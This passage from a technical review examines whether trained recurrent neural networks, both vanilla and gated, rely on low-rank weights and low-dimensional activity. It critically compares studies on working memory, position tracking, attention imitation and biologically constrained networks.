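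Intermediate preferences gave intermediate ranks. In numerically optimized networks, the rank of W rose as the penalty on large weights was reduced, but the participation ratio of the activity hardly changed. Most of the variance came from the strongly amplified activity at the end of the chain, while small disturbances in other directions earlier in the delay affected the output most. A low-rank model fitted by squared error could therefore reach a high R² on such a network and still omit the directions that carry the memory. These networks were also the most sensitive to noise. When Qian and Pehlevan penalized that sensitivity, the dimension of the activity did grow as the penalty on large weights was reduced, so low-dimensional activity no longer hid the high rank.

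### Testing low-rank results in full-rank networks

Low-rank networks can also inform the study of full-rank ones without fitting. Researchers can derive a prediction from a small latent system and test it in networks trained without a rank limit. Dinc and colleagues did this with their "ghost" mechanism, in which dκ/dt = r + κ². When r is negative, this equation has two fixed points. They merge at r = 0 and disappear when r is positive, leaving a ghost, a region where the state slows down without stopping. Starting from κ = 0, the state takes a time of π/(2√r) to escape.

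The simplest task requires an output of 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T, so the ideal value of r is π²/(4T²). If r falls below a quarter of this value, the escape takes longer than the whole trial and the output never switches on. Small changes in r then make no difference to the loss, so gradient descent stops. Dinc and colleagues call this range of r a no-learning zone. For a loss summed over the trial, a learning rate above 3π⁴/(32T⁵) is enough to move r from its ideal value into this zone. Doubling the delay therefore divides the largest usable learning rate by 32.

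Rank-one networks of 100 units behaved largely as predicted. With a suitable learning rate, the loss dropped suddenly as a ghost formed and then oscillated. With a higher rate, a pair of fixed points appeared and learning stopped. Unlike the one-variable model, these networks could eventually escape the oscillations, because they could also sharpen the curvature of the flow around the ghost.

Full-rank networks of the same size shared several of these features. They formed ghosts on two working-memory tasks, which Dinc and colleagues identified by a Jacobian with one eigenvalue near zero and all the others negative. They also had a critical learning rate and no-learning zones. In one network stuck in such a zone, most tanh units were far from saturation, so saturation, a common cause of vanishing gradients, did not explain the failure.

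On the simplest task, the critical learning rate of full-rank networks was nearly a hundred times that of rank-one networks, and their loss dropped suddenly up to a hundred times sooner. The mechanism also differed in part on a task that required reporting one of two cues after a delay. A rank-two network formed a ghost for each cue, while the full-rank network formed a ghost for one cue and delayed its response to the other by following a curved path through state space. Using the rank-two network as a model of the full-rank one would therefore have given the wrong mechanism for the second cue.

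The most direct evidence of a shared cause comes from making the network's output more gradual. In the one-variable model, the gradient in a no-learning zone is exactly zero only if the output jumps abruptly from 0 to 1, and a more gradual output restores a small gradient. Of 100 rank-one networks trained at a high learning rate, 74 learned the task at some point and 48 ended up stuck. A more gradual output allowed the stuck networks to learn again. It also raised the accuracy of full-rank networks on the two-cue task, in some cases to 100 percent, but an output that was too gradual prevented lasting learning.

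Dinc and colleagues repeated the learning-rate experiments with many random starting weights, but they examined the fixed points and ghosts of only one representative full-rank network for each working-memory task. Networks trained on the same task can differ greatly, so the learning failures are better established as a general property than the arrangement of ghosts is.

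## Tasks that need more than a few dimensions

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with a few inputs and outputs, so the solutions may be low-dimensional only because the tasks are simple. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, low dimensionality in brain recordings is probably to be expected, because laboratory tasks and stimuli cover such a narrow range.

### A limit set by the task

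Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, calculated how many dimensions a task allows. As in the earlier argument about short recordings of motor cortex, activity that takes a correlation time t_c to change appreciably can turn in a new direction only about T/t_c times during a reach of T = 600 milliseconds. If a monkey reaches in all directions, the same argument applies to the angle of the reach. The angle covers 2π radians, and activity differs appreciably only between reaches that are more than a correlation angle θ_c apart. The two counts multiply, and the proof supplies the constant:

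NTC = (2/π) (T/t_c) (2π/θ_c) = 4T/(t_c θ_c)

Gao and colleagues proved that the participation ratio of trial-averaged activity cannot exceed either the neural task complexity (NTC) or the number of recorded neurons. They computed all three numbers for two monkeys that reached in eight directions.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation time | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation angle | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
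| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The dimension was far below the number of neurons but within a factor of two of the NTC. Gao and colleagues concluded that the activity was about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allowed. Discarding up to two thirds of the neurons hardly changed the dimension, but analysing shorter pieces of the movement lowered it roughly in proportion to T/t_c. If the unrecorded neurons vary as smoothly as the recorded ones, recording the whole motor cortex would not raise the dimension above 10.5 and 8.6.

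A low dimension is evidence about the circuit only if it is well below both limits. Gao and colleagues showed that this can happen by constructing a fast circuit that amplifies a few directions and therefore stays low-dimensional even in a long recording. The NTC depends on the network as well as the task, because the correlation time is a property of the network.

The same limit affects the weights of trained networks. If a simple task keeps the unit outputs within D dimensions, the matrix WP from the earlier argument reproduces the trajectories with rank D or less, whatever W training produced. On such a task, a method that looks for a low-rank substitute will find one. Making the task harder in controlled steps shows whether the rank rises with difficulty.

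### Raising the demand step by step

In the K-back task, the network has to store K bits and update all of them whenever a new input arrives. Valente and colleagues used series of up to 12 inputs, each lasting 50 milliseconds, and networks of 512 units. They trained low-rank networks directly on the task for K from 2 to 6 and found that a rank of K was necessary and sufficient. They also trained full-rank networks with g = 0.8 and applied LINT, which fits a low-rank network to another network's activity. A rank of K was enough to reproduce the full-rank networks' trajectories and answers, so the rank that LINT finds grows linearly with K.

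With K = 6, the memory can have 64 different contents, yet six latent variables and one input confine the state x to seven dimensions. The rank matches the number of independent bits, not the number of possible contents. In principle, one latent variable could store all six bits as 64 closely spaced values, but noise would easily blur them. Training needed rank K in practice, but a lower rank has not been proved impossible.

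In a second graded test, Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce between one and five sine waves at once, and the number of operative dimensions rose with the number of waves. It also rose when they gave the networks higher-dimensional inputs and kept the outputs the same. They found a small operative subspace in networks trained on sequential MNIST too, which read images of handwritten digits as a sequence, but left open whether the method would extend to harder problems.

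### Keeping track of a position

A task can also be hard when the network has little to store. A network that tracks its position has to store only one quantity, but small errors add up, and the estimate should stay accurate at speeds that were absent from training.

Hawes and Nolan trained vanilla networks on this problem by reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards for its actions instead of target outputs. The network controls an agent on a track 200 units long, with a reward zone 10 units wide in the middle. At each step, the network chooses whether the agent stops or goes. If the agent goes, it advances at a randomly drawn speed, which the network then receives as an input. Stopping in the zone earns a reward, and each unnecessary stop incurs a small penalty. On half of the trials, a cue signal is on while the agent is in the zone. On the others, the network has to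 add up the speeds to track the agent's position.

The study included 162 models, from 54 configurations trained with three random seeds each. The recurrent networks had 64, 256 or 512 ReLU or tanh units. About half of the models earned more than 95 percent of the available reward. The rank results come from one of them, with 512 ReLU units.

This network initially looked low-rank. The first two principal components of its activity traced a loop that followed the agent's location. When Hawes and Nolan fixed these two components at their values for the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track. When they used the values for distant locations, it did not stop at all. W had full rank, but its two largest singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest, and their output directions closely matched the first two principal components.

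When W was truncated to its five largest pieces, the agent still collected over 75 percent of the rewards but made many extra stops after the zone. Collecting more than 99 percent took at least 224 pieces. Weak pieces mattered more at unfamiliar speeds. At half the training speed, the agent collected no rewards on uncued trials with 128 pieces, because it either never stopped or tended to overshoot the zone. At double speed, it stopped too early unless the network kept more than 128 pieces. Low-rank versions still did well on cued trials at new speeds, so truncation mainly damaged the internal estimate of position.

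A second task placed the agent in a two-dimensional maze, where one of five context cues indicated which zone held the reward. The network received its speed, its heading and signals about nearby walls, and could move in eight directions or stop. Hawes and Nolan evaluated one context in one trained network. Rank 16 was enough to earn all the rewards on cued trials, and rank 64 was enough on uncued trials too. At rank 64, however, the agent took less efficient routes, and a decoder could recover its location from the activity with an R² of at most about 0.7. Both measures kept improving as Hawes and Nolan restored more pieces. As on the track, the network could earn all the rewards with fewer pieces than it needed to track position accurately, but the maze required fewer pieces for full reward.

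### How weak directions could correct errors

To find out what the weak pieces contribute, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent along the track at constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. The activity along p₁ and p₂, the directions that the two largest pieces write to, then overshot or undershot the value for the agent's new location, depending on where the agent was. The full network returned to the correct values one step later, but it did not if they truncated W to two pieces just before that step. The error was smaller with four pieces, and matching the full network took more than 224 pieces. In the maze, truncation to rank 2 raised the error after one step from below 0.2 to above 1.0 activity units.

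Hawes and Nolan concluded that the two strong pieces keep the estimate of location, and that many weak ones jointly supply a correction that depends on speed and location. For a further test, they rewrote W in the coordinates p. The coupling from direction j to direction i is then

p_iᵀWp_j = s_i (q_iᵀp_j)

With the network running at half speed, deleting the coupling of direction 1 or 2 to itself reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero, while deleting the self-couplings from the fourth direction onward made no difference. Deleting the couplings from weaker directions into direction 1 or 2 also quickly reduced the reward to zero. Deleting couplings into the weaker directions left the reward above 99 percent.

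The evidence that the weak directions matter is good, but the evidence for a dedicated correction signal is weaker. Let r be the list of unit outputs. The recurrent input along p₁ is

p₁ᵀWr = s₁ (q₁ᵀr)

Because the vectors p are perpendicular to each other, this number is the same whether W keeps two pieces or all 512. In a linear network, truncation just before the correcting step could not have changed the activity along p₁ or p₂ at that step, so the effect must come from the ReLU. The weak pieces change each unit's total input, which affects which units are above zero and so changes the activity along p₁ after the ReLU. Truncation may therefore have removed a learned correction, or a background of small inputs that the strong pieces had adapted to during training. ΔW depends on W0 in a similar way.

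The result of deleting couplings has a second explanation. Any part of the speed input outside p₁ and p₂ can reach these directions only through couplings from the weaker ones. Deleting those couplings can therefore block the speed signal, and a network without that signal cannot track its position, whether or not it can correct errors.

### What truncation leaves open

Hawes and Nolan only truncated W. They did not fit a low-rank network to the agent's activity or train one on the task. Truncation discards components by size, which is a poor guide to how much the network uses them. The figure of 224 therefore shows that this network uses its weak components, not that the task requires them.

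Another of their experiments bears directly on this question. They kept the first D principal components of the activity, held all others at their average, and fed the result back into the network and on to its output layers. If P is the projection onto the components they kept and r̄ is the average activity, the recurrent input becomes

WPr + W(1 − P)r̄

The second term is constant, so it acts as a fixed input to each unit. The matrix in the first term has rank at most D. Running the network with D components is therefore the same as running a network of rank at most D with adjusted constant inputs and output layers. With 15 components, the agent collected more than 99 percent of the rewards on both cued and uncued trials. A network of rank at most 15 can thus do the task at training speeds, and its weights come from the same network that needed 224 pieces under truncation.

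At new speeds, the network needed more than 35 components to earn the same reward. Accurate tracking at unfamiliar speeds therefore took this network many more directions than the two that dominate its activity, which supports Hawes and Nolan's main claim. A network trained from the start under a rank limit might need fewer.

### Networks trained at low rank

Training at a fixed rank is the more direct test, and the results depend on what the task requires. In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026) trained networks to steer an agent toward a moving target in a square arena. The network received both starting positions and then only the target's velocity at each step. The loss depended only on the final distance between agent and target. The target wandered randomly on three quarters of the trials and followed one of a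 few typical routes on the rest.

An agent can solve this task by always heading for the target's current position, or it can anticipate where the target is going. Redman and colleagues measured anticipation by how closely the agent's path followed the straight line from its start to the target's final position. On typical routes, an unconstrained network ended a median of 0.018 metres from the target, compared with 0.077 metres for a control that moved just as fast but always headed for the target's current position.

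They then trained networks of different ranks. Low-rank networks pursued the target well, but only networks of high enough rank anticipated it. All the networks represented the target's position relative to the agent, while the high-rank ones also represented where both were in the arena.

Four numbers specify those two locations, so four latent variables might be enough to hold them. By the approximation theorem for low-rank networks, a network with enough units and suitable populations can approximate any dynamics in as many variables as its rank. High rank may therefore be unnecessary for expressing an anticipating solution, but it may make one easier for gradient descent to find. A loss that measures only the final distance also does little to favor a better route once simple pursuit works.

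Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, found that low rank helped under changed conditions, the opposite pattern. They wrote the recurrent weights as a product of two thin matrices, which limits the rank from the start of training, and optionally deleted a random share of the connections. They trained the networks to imitate recorded play by an expert program on two Atari games and a simulated running robot, then let the networks act on their own, so that each action affected the next input.

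On the game Seaquest, high-rank networks with few deleted connections did best under familiar conditions. Averaged over five kinds of altered input, the best were low-rank closed-form continuous-time networks, which use a trained gate to blend the outputs of two vanilla networks. Low-rank versions of the other architectures did about as well as high-rank ones or better. Deleting connections did not give the same protection against altered input.

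Their explanation starts from a disturbance e to the network's state, which the recurrent weights W turn into We. If W has few large singular values, the disturbance affects few directions at the next step. In the trained networks, lowering the rank of W reduced both its largest singular value and the dimension of the activity that the recurrent weights produced.

They also found that ΔW was larger than W0, whereas Schuessler and colleagues had found it much smaller on their simple tasks. Tumma and colleagues took this as a sign that harder tasks require weight changes of higher rank. They proposed a "task dimension gap", in which training without altered inputs leads to higher-rank changes than robust control needs. But they measured the size of ΔW, which does not determine its rank, since a rank-one matrix can be arbitrarily large. The gap is therefore a hypothesis, and one could test it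 by computing the singular values of ΔW.

The two results on changed conditions are compatible. Tumma and colleagues limited the rank before training, so the network could adapt to the limit, while Hawes and Nolan imposed it on a network that had trained without one. The tasks also differ in how much memory they need. In the Atari games the last few frames are usually enough, and Tumma and colleagues argue that a long memory can even do harm by picking up spurious relations. By contrast, an agent that lost track of its position a hundred steps ago cannot recover it from recent speeds.

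Low rank can also help a network generalize to new input values. Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, trained networks to wait after a "Set" signal for an interval indicated by the strength of a constant cue. Rank-two networks matched unconstrained ones on the four cue strengths used in training and on strengths in between. With cues stronger than any used in training, the rank-two networks produced longer intervals, while the unconstrained networks stopped producing the required output.

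The advantage disappeared when the networks had to measure the interval themselves from the time between two pulses. That task required rank three, and neither kind of network could produce intervals much longer than those in training. Beiran and colleagues then added a constant cue that indicated whether the interval came from a short range (800 to 1550 milliseconds) or a long one (1600 to 3100). In the rank-three networks, new values of this cue shifted the whole range of intervals they could produce, but in the unconstrained networks the cue had little effect. Low rank therefore helped only when combined with a constant input that could speed up or slow down the latent dynamics.

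*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reports a related benefit from limiting the activity instead of the weights. A network learned to follow a sine wave and then had to continue it using its own output as input. Its error grew more slowly when its activity had to stay in a fixed low-dimensional region.

### How many past inputs a state can keep

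Tracking a position compresses the past into one quantity. Other tasks require the network to keep many inputs separate, and for these Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a different measure of rank. They put the derivatives of the current unit outputs r(t) with respect to every past input side by side in one matrix:

J(t) = [∂r(t)/∂u(1), ∂r(t)/∂u(2), …, ∂r(t)/∂u(t)]

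If two past inputs push the state in the same direction, their columns are parallel and the network cannot separate their effects. Dobson and Ragni measured the number of distinct directions by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The 3-by-3 matrix in the first section has singular values 16, 4 and 1, so its rank is three but its stable rank is 273/256, or about 1.07.

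A low-rank W limits the rank of J(t) because the state x stays in the span of the vectors m and the input vectors. If W has rank R, J(t) has rank at most R plus the number of input signals. But a high-rank W does not guarantee a high-rank J(t). Dobson and Ragni ran networks of 200 units for 100 steps, and the stable rank of J(t) levelled off far below 200, even when W was orthogonal and all its singular values were therefore equal. Orthogonal weights prevent gradients from vanishing in a linear network, so the levelling off is a separate problem from vanishing gradients.

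They avoided it with a network whose recurrent weights are not trained. The units form blocks of eight, one block for each time step, and W copies each block into the next. New input enters only the first block. This chain is like the one Bordelon and colleagues used for the fading total, and the stable rank of its J(t) kept growing in step with time on random inputs.

Dobson and Ragni compared the chain with a vanilla network and an orthogonal network of the same size on two tests of long memory. In the copy task, the network reads ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, waits 100 or 250 steps, and then must reproduce them. In the adding problem, it reads a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of those two. The chain solved both tasks at every length. The vanilla network diverged. The orthogonal network came close to solving the copy task at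 the shorter delay but then lost the solution, and it never did better than a constant guess on the adding problem.

The comparison reflects what these networks can learn more than what the tasks require. The copy task involves ten symbols of three bits each, or 30 bits, so a rank of about 30 would be enough if it followed the pattern of K-back. The chain for the shorter delay has 960 units and a W of rank 952 because it stores every time step, including the blank ones. The adding problem can be solved at any length with one latent variable. A ReLU unit whose total input is the number plus the marker minus 1 outputs the number if the marker is 1 and zero otherwise, and the latent variable adds up these outputs.

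J(t) also measures only how the state responds to small changes in the inputs. A flip-flop network stores its bits in stable states, where small differences in the size of a past pulse die out, so its J(t) shrinks toward zero even though the memory stays intact. A low stable rank is therefore a much bigger problem for a network that has to store exact values than for one that only has to store which of several events happened.

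## Gated, constrained and other network types

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from vanilla networks whose weights can take either sign. Machine learning relied for years on gated networks, and brain circuits have constraints that vanilla networks lack. Researchers have to check separately whether low-rank structure carries over to each type, because most studies measured only one or two of four quantities: the activity, the weights W, the weight change ΔW and the part of W in use.

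### How gates work and why they complicate the theory

A network of gated recurrent units (GRU) computes, for every unit and at every step, how much of the old state to keep:

x(t+1) = α ⊙ x(t) + (1 − α) ⊙ tanh(W(β ⊙ x(t)) + b u(t))

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates α and β are vectors of N numbers between 0 and 1. The gate α sets the share of its old state that each unit keeps, and β sets how strongly each unit's old state feeds into the new one. Each gate depends on the state and the input through its own recurrent matrix and input weights, so a GRU has three recurrent matrices. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network has four, and it gives each unit a second number, the cell. Three gates control how much of the cell the unit keeps, how much new input it adds to the cell and how much of the cell it passes on.

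The reduction of a low-rank vanilla network to R equations does not carry over to gated networks. In a vanilla network, the leak shrinks every entry of the state by the same factor, so the state stays in the span of the vectors m and the input vectors. A gate multiplies each entry by its own factor. For example, if the state is (1, 2, 2) and the gate α is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), their product is (0.9, 1, 1), which points in a new direction. The state can therefore leave that span even if every matrix in the network has rank one, and the equations for κ no longer form a closed system.

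Gating also complicates theories of large random networks, which replace the recurrent input to each unit with a random process that has the same statistics. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) uses a separate process for each gate, four in total for an LSTM, and its effective equations depend on the network's whole past.

### An LSTM that classifies film reviews

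Schuessler and colleagues tested whether the low rank of ΔW extends to a gated network and a less artificial task. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 256 units to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set had 6,920 sentences of about 20 words each, and the network received each word as a fixed vector of 100 numbers. They drew the initial weights uniformly between −1/16 and 1/16, which corresponds to an initialization strength g of about 0.58.

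After training, Schuessler and colleagues truncated the LSTM's recurrent weights in both layers and the weights between the layers, all at the same rank. When they kept W0 and truncated only ΔW, rank 10 was enough to restore the accuracy of the trained network. When they truncated all of W, they had to keep more than half of the 256 singular components to come close to that accuracy. The vanilla networks showed the same contrast between ΔW and W. Schuessler and colleagues did not report the dimension of the LSTM's activity.

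For an LSTM, they stacked the matrices of the three gates and the cell into one matrix with 1024 rows and 256 columns. A ΔW of rank 10 therefore means that training changed how all four respond to the same ten patterns of activity. Low rank can also save storage, because a rank-10 change takes 12,800 numbers, about 5 percent of the 262,144 weights, and W0 can be regenerated from its random seed.

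The result depends on the training settings. Schuessler and colleagues chose a learning rate low enough for the loss to fall smoothly. At higher rates, the loss curves became rugged, ΔW grew until it replaced the initial weights, and its effective rank was much higher. The task is also less demanding than one might expect from its 100-dimensional input, because the output is a single label and small errors in the network's score matter only if they change its sign.

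### Singular values of the weight change in deeper networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InRank*, studied ΔW under the name "cumulative weight updates". Their theory covers a linear feedforward network with two weight matrices. If the inputs are perpendicular to one another and the initial weights are aligned with the directions of the target, each piece of the product of the two matrices grows separately. A piece that starts at size u₀ and has the target size s follows

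u(ℓ) = s e^(2sℓ) / (e^(2sℓ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where ℓ is the learning time in suitable units. If u₀ = 0.01, a piece with target 3 reaches half its final size at ℓ = 0.95. A piece with target 1 has then reached only 6 percent of its final size, and it takes until 2.30 to reach half. The growth of strong pieces before weak ones resembles the third premise in the explanation for vanilla networks, although the recurrent case needs a separate derivation.

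Zhao, Chen and colleagues then plotted the singular values of ΔW as several kinds of network trained. In vanilla networks, a few values stood out. In two-layer GRUs and LSTMs, all the singular values rose above zero. The low-rank pattern became clear only when they increased the depth to four layers for the GRU and six for the LSTM, leaving the other settings unchanged.

However, the deeper gated networks, which showed the clearest low-rank changes, generalized worse. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues restored the four-layer GRU's normal performance on new data by lowering the learning rate or using larger batches, the low-rank pattern faded.

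The difference between architectures has been attributed to the complexity of their activation functions. Entry-by-entry products probably matter too. The gradient for the gate α contains the product of each unit's sensitivity and the difference between its old state and its new candidate state. These products point in directions that neither factor has, so training draws on a larger set of vectors than in a linear vanilla network. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

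### Do the two LSTM results conflict?

The two-layer LSTM of Schuessler and colleagues had a ΔW with a few large singular values, while the two-layer LSTMs of Zhao, Chen and colleagues showed no clear pattern. The two results do not conflict about function, because Zhao, Chen and colleagues looked only at singular values and did not run truncated networks, and a matrix whose singular values are all above zero can still have a functional rank of ten. Two-way classification is also a lenient test of function.

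Schuessler and colleagues found higher rank at higher learning rates, but the four-layer GRU lost its low-rank pattern at a lower learning rate. The networks, tasks and starting points differed, so neither trend can be assumed to hold generally. Truncating ΔW in the second study's GRUs and LSTMs and measuring their performance would show whether they are functionally low-rank. So far, the evidence that gated networks learn through low-rank changes comes mainly from one network design trained on one task.

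*InRank* also trained GPT-2 language models, which are not recurrent, with a method that adds rank when needed. The fully connected layers ended at an average rank of 254 out of 768 in the smallest model and 312 out of 1280 in the largest. Prediction quality was close to or better than that of the full-rank models. These ranks are low relative to matrix size, but a latent system with that many dimensions is far too large to plot.

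### Fixed points shared between architectures

The evidence that gated and vanilla networks resemble each other is stronger for their dynamics than for their weights. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of networks of common types on tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the activity (how the states are arranged relative to one another) often differed greatly between architectures, but the fixed points, the transitions between them and the linearized dynamics around them were often the same.

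The gated network that Smith and colleagues trained on three-channel memory has stable states separated by saddles, like the vanilla flip-flop network of Sussillo and Barak. Krause and colleagues saw such similarities between gated and vanilla networks as a reason to expect that operative dimensions are also meaningful for GRUs and LSTMs. They developed the method on vanilla networks, so this is an inference. In a GRU, removing a direction from a gate's matrix changes how much each unit keeps of its old state, so the simple formula for the effect of a removal no longer holds, and one would have to search each matrix separately.

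Two architectures can have the same arrangement of fixed points but weights of very different rank, so shared fixed points are evidence only about activity.

### Gated networks that learn attention

Attention, the central operation of transformer models, gives a gated network a task whose required memory can be counted exactly. In the linear version, each input produces three vectors, called the value v, the key k and the query q, by multiplication with three weight matrices. The output is A(t) q(t), where

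A(t) = v(1)k(1)ᵀ + … + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

For inputs with d entries, a recurrent network that reproduces this needs d² units to store A and another d units to hold the current query. If the value matrix is invertible, one can rewrite the layer so that the keys equal the values. This makes A symmetric, so d(d+1)/2 units are enough to store it.

Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, trained linear recurrent networks to imitate such a layer. Each unit multiplied its old state by its own trained number λ, and the gates multiplied together two linear functions of the input or of the state. With d = 4 and 100 units, they could remove 86 units after training without changing the output. The remaining 14 match the calculation, which gives ten for A and four for the query. The ten had λ = 1, so they added up their inputs without forgetting, and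 the four had λ = 0. Comparing the trained network's formula with the attention layer's, term by term, showed that the two also agree outside the range of the training data.

The network needs fewer units if the attention layer has low-rank weights. With value and key matrices of rank r, A has at most r² independent entries, which for d = 64 and r = 4 is 16 instead of 2,080. Networks of different sizes learned a more compact solution when the layer they imitated had low-rank weights, and also on a regression task for which the best linear attention layer is known to be low-rank. On the imitation task, training needed about twice the minimum number of units. On the regression task, the networks came close to the loss of the best attention layer with about as many units as the low-rank calculation gives.

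This experiment measured the number of state variables in use, which is closest to the dimension of the activity. The recurrent matrix in these networks is diagonal, with the values λ on the diagonal, so after unused units are removed, its rank equals the number of units that store A. That rank is ten for d = 4 and grows with the square of d. Low-rank attention weights thus correspond to a small number of latent variables in the recurrent network.

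Ordinary gated networks did not learn this solution. A single LSTM layer can in principle implement linear attention, but trained LSTMs imitated a linear attention layer about as poorly as GRUs, which cannot implement it. On the regression task, however, the GRU did best of the nonlinear networks. Its method must therefore differ from linear attention, so the compact solution does not show how a GRU solves the task.

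The linear networks were simplified versions of state-space models such as LRU and Mamba, which also combine linear recurrence with multiplication between signals. Adding an input gate to LRU made it much better at imitating attention. Zucchet and colleagues compared what these models can compute and how well they learn it, but did not measure the rank of the trained matrices.

### Separate excitatory and inhibitory units

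Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a rule called Dale's law. In a network, this rule requires all the weights in a column of W to have the same sign. *Learning better with Dale's Law*, by Li, Cornford and colleagues, reports that a standard network learns less well when its units are divided into excitatory and inhibitory groups.

The rule also gives W a large singular component before any training, so a large singular value need not reflect learning. Suppose the weights of an untrained network have the absolute values of draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation g/√N, and each unit's type sets the sign of its outgoing weights. The average size of a weight is then about 0.8 g/√N. A matrix containing only these averages, with their signs, has identical rows and therefore rank one, and it accounts for 2/π, or 64 percent, of the sum of the squared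 weights. With 100 units, its singular value is about 8g, while the remaining random part has none above about 1.2g. The presence of this component before training is consistent with the sign-constrained networks of Fanthomme and Monasson, in which the largest component was nearly perpendicular to every readout vector.

A test based on function avoids this problem. Krause and colleagues applied operative dimensions to vanilla networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, and to networks with nonlinearities other than tanh. In both cases, a low-dimensional part of W was again enough for the task. This evidence concerns the part of W that the network uses. Langdon and Engel's latent circuits also worked on a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

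### Divisive normalization

In many parts of the cortex, inhibition divides a neuron's response by the activity of a surrounding pool instead of subtracting from it. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalization. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, built a recurrent network around it:

τ₁ dx/dt = −x + (W₁φ(x) + bu) / (η + y)

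τ₂ dy/dt = −y + W₂φ(x)

Here x is the state of the excitatory units, y is the state of an equally large inhibitory pool, η is a list of positive constants, and the division applies entry by entry. All recurrent weights are positive. The networks were trained, with noise in their states, to keep track of an angle. In one task they received the angular velocity at each of 256 steps, and in the other they had to remember an angle during a delay of 50 to 400 steps without input. GRUs and LSTMs did not learn the delay task at any learning rate Gu and colleagues tried.

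To measure rank, Gu and colleagues joined all the recurrent matrices of a network and counted how many singular values it took for their squares to add up to 99 percent of the total for all singular values. The table gives this effective rank for networks with tanh units on the velocity task, averaged over five training runs. The subtractive network is a control that subtracts y instead of dividing by it.

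| Network | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 17.2 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| Subtractive | 25.2 | 40.2 | 52.2 |
| GRU | 60.0 | 120.6 | 240.2 |
| LSTM | 61.0 | 122.0 | 244.0 |

The divisive network has by far the lowest effective rank, but this was measured on W, which includes the initial weights, and those differed greatly between networks. The GRU and LSTM began with random weights of both signs. Random matrix theory predicts an effective rank of about 245 for an untrained GRU of 256 units and about 247 for an untrained LSTM. Their values after training are only slightly lower, so we can infer almost nothing from them about what training added.

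The divisive network started with nearly equal positive weights. With 256 units, each weight was close to 1/256 and varied by about 6 percent, if the published spread of the initial values is a standard deviation. Such a matrix is nearly rank one, with a single component holding 99.6 percent of the squared weights. If so, training raised the effective rank from 1 to about 35, the opposite of the "self-compression" that Gu and colleagues describe. Computing the rank of ΔW for all four networks would show how much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

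The subtractive network is a fairer comparison because its equations are otherwise nearly the same, and the gap is much smaller, 35 against 52. Division is also not sufficient for a low rank. ORGaNICs, an earlier model of a cortical circuit that combines division with other mechanisms, formed similar slow states on these tasks, but its effective rank grew in proportion to its size.

Gu and colleagues attribute the lower rank to the gradient. Updates to a unit's incoming weights are divided by η + y, so the weights of strongly inhibited units change less. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not formally minimize the rank. Dividing the rows of a matrix by positive numbers leaves its rank unchanged, so the scaling cannot lower the rank of any single update. It could only affect which updates dominate during training.

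In a more direct test, Gu and colleagues limited the rank during training. They wrote each recurrent matrix in their 128-unit networks as a product of two thinner matrices, with a maximum rank of 8, 16, 24 or 32. The networks performed nearly as well as unrestricted ones even with a limit of 8, and their effective rank settled at about 4 on the velocity task and about 2 on the delay task, whatever the limit. On the delay task, a limit of 32 often made training slower and less reliable than a limit of 8.

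The fixed points also differed between the networks, which is a counterexample to the universality result. On the velocity task, GRUs and LSTMs mostly formed alternating stable points and saddles around the ring of angles. The divisive network had more saddles than stable points, which let the input move the state smoothly along the ring. About 90 percent of the divisive networks formed a usable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. Separate stable points work better over long periods because they stop the state from drifting. When Gu and colleagues ran the networks for up to 2,048 steps on the velocity task, the divisive network's error kept growing, while the error of the others stayed bounded.

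### Fitting a small system to a gated network

In 2022, Valente and colleagues left extending LINT to gated networks for future work. The later methods compared above, up to the factorized networks of Li and colleagues, also fit networks without gates.

A researcher can run LINT on the recorded activity of a GRU because the method does not use the original weights, but the fit would be hard to interpret. Each unit in the fitted network has the same fixed time constant, while a GRU unit's time constant changes with the state and the input. The fit would have to reproduce these changes with recurrent feedback, so its latent variables could match the activity even if its mechanism was wrong. Silencing the same units in both networks would test the mechanism, as it did for vanilla networks. A closer match would need a low-rank network with gates, and the researcher would have to define vectors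 m and n for each of its matrices.

The table lists the quantity that each study tested, and what it left unmeasured.

| Network type | Quantity tested | Result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM, film reviews (Schuessler and colleagues) | ΔW and W, by truncation | Rank 10 for ΔW; more than 128 of 256 for W | Dimension of the activity |
| GRU and LSTM (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) | Singular values of ΔW | Clearly low-rank only with 4 (GRU) or 6 (LSTM) layers; faded in the GRU after retuning | Performance after truncation |
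| Vanilla and gated networks (Maheswaranathan and colleagues) | Activity and fixed points | Geometry differs; fixed points often agree | Rank of W and ΔW |
| Closed-form continuous-time networks (Tumma and colleagues) | W, limited to low rank in training | Best results on altered inputs in one game | Functional rank of ΔW |
| Linear gated networks imitating attention (Zucchet and colleagues) | Number of units in use | 14 of 100 for d = 4; fewer if the attention weights are low-rank | Rank of ΔW |
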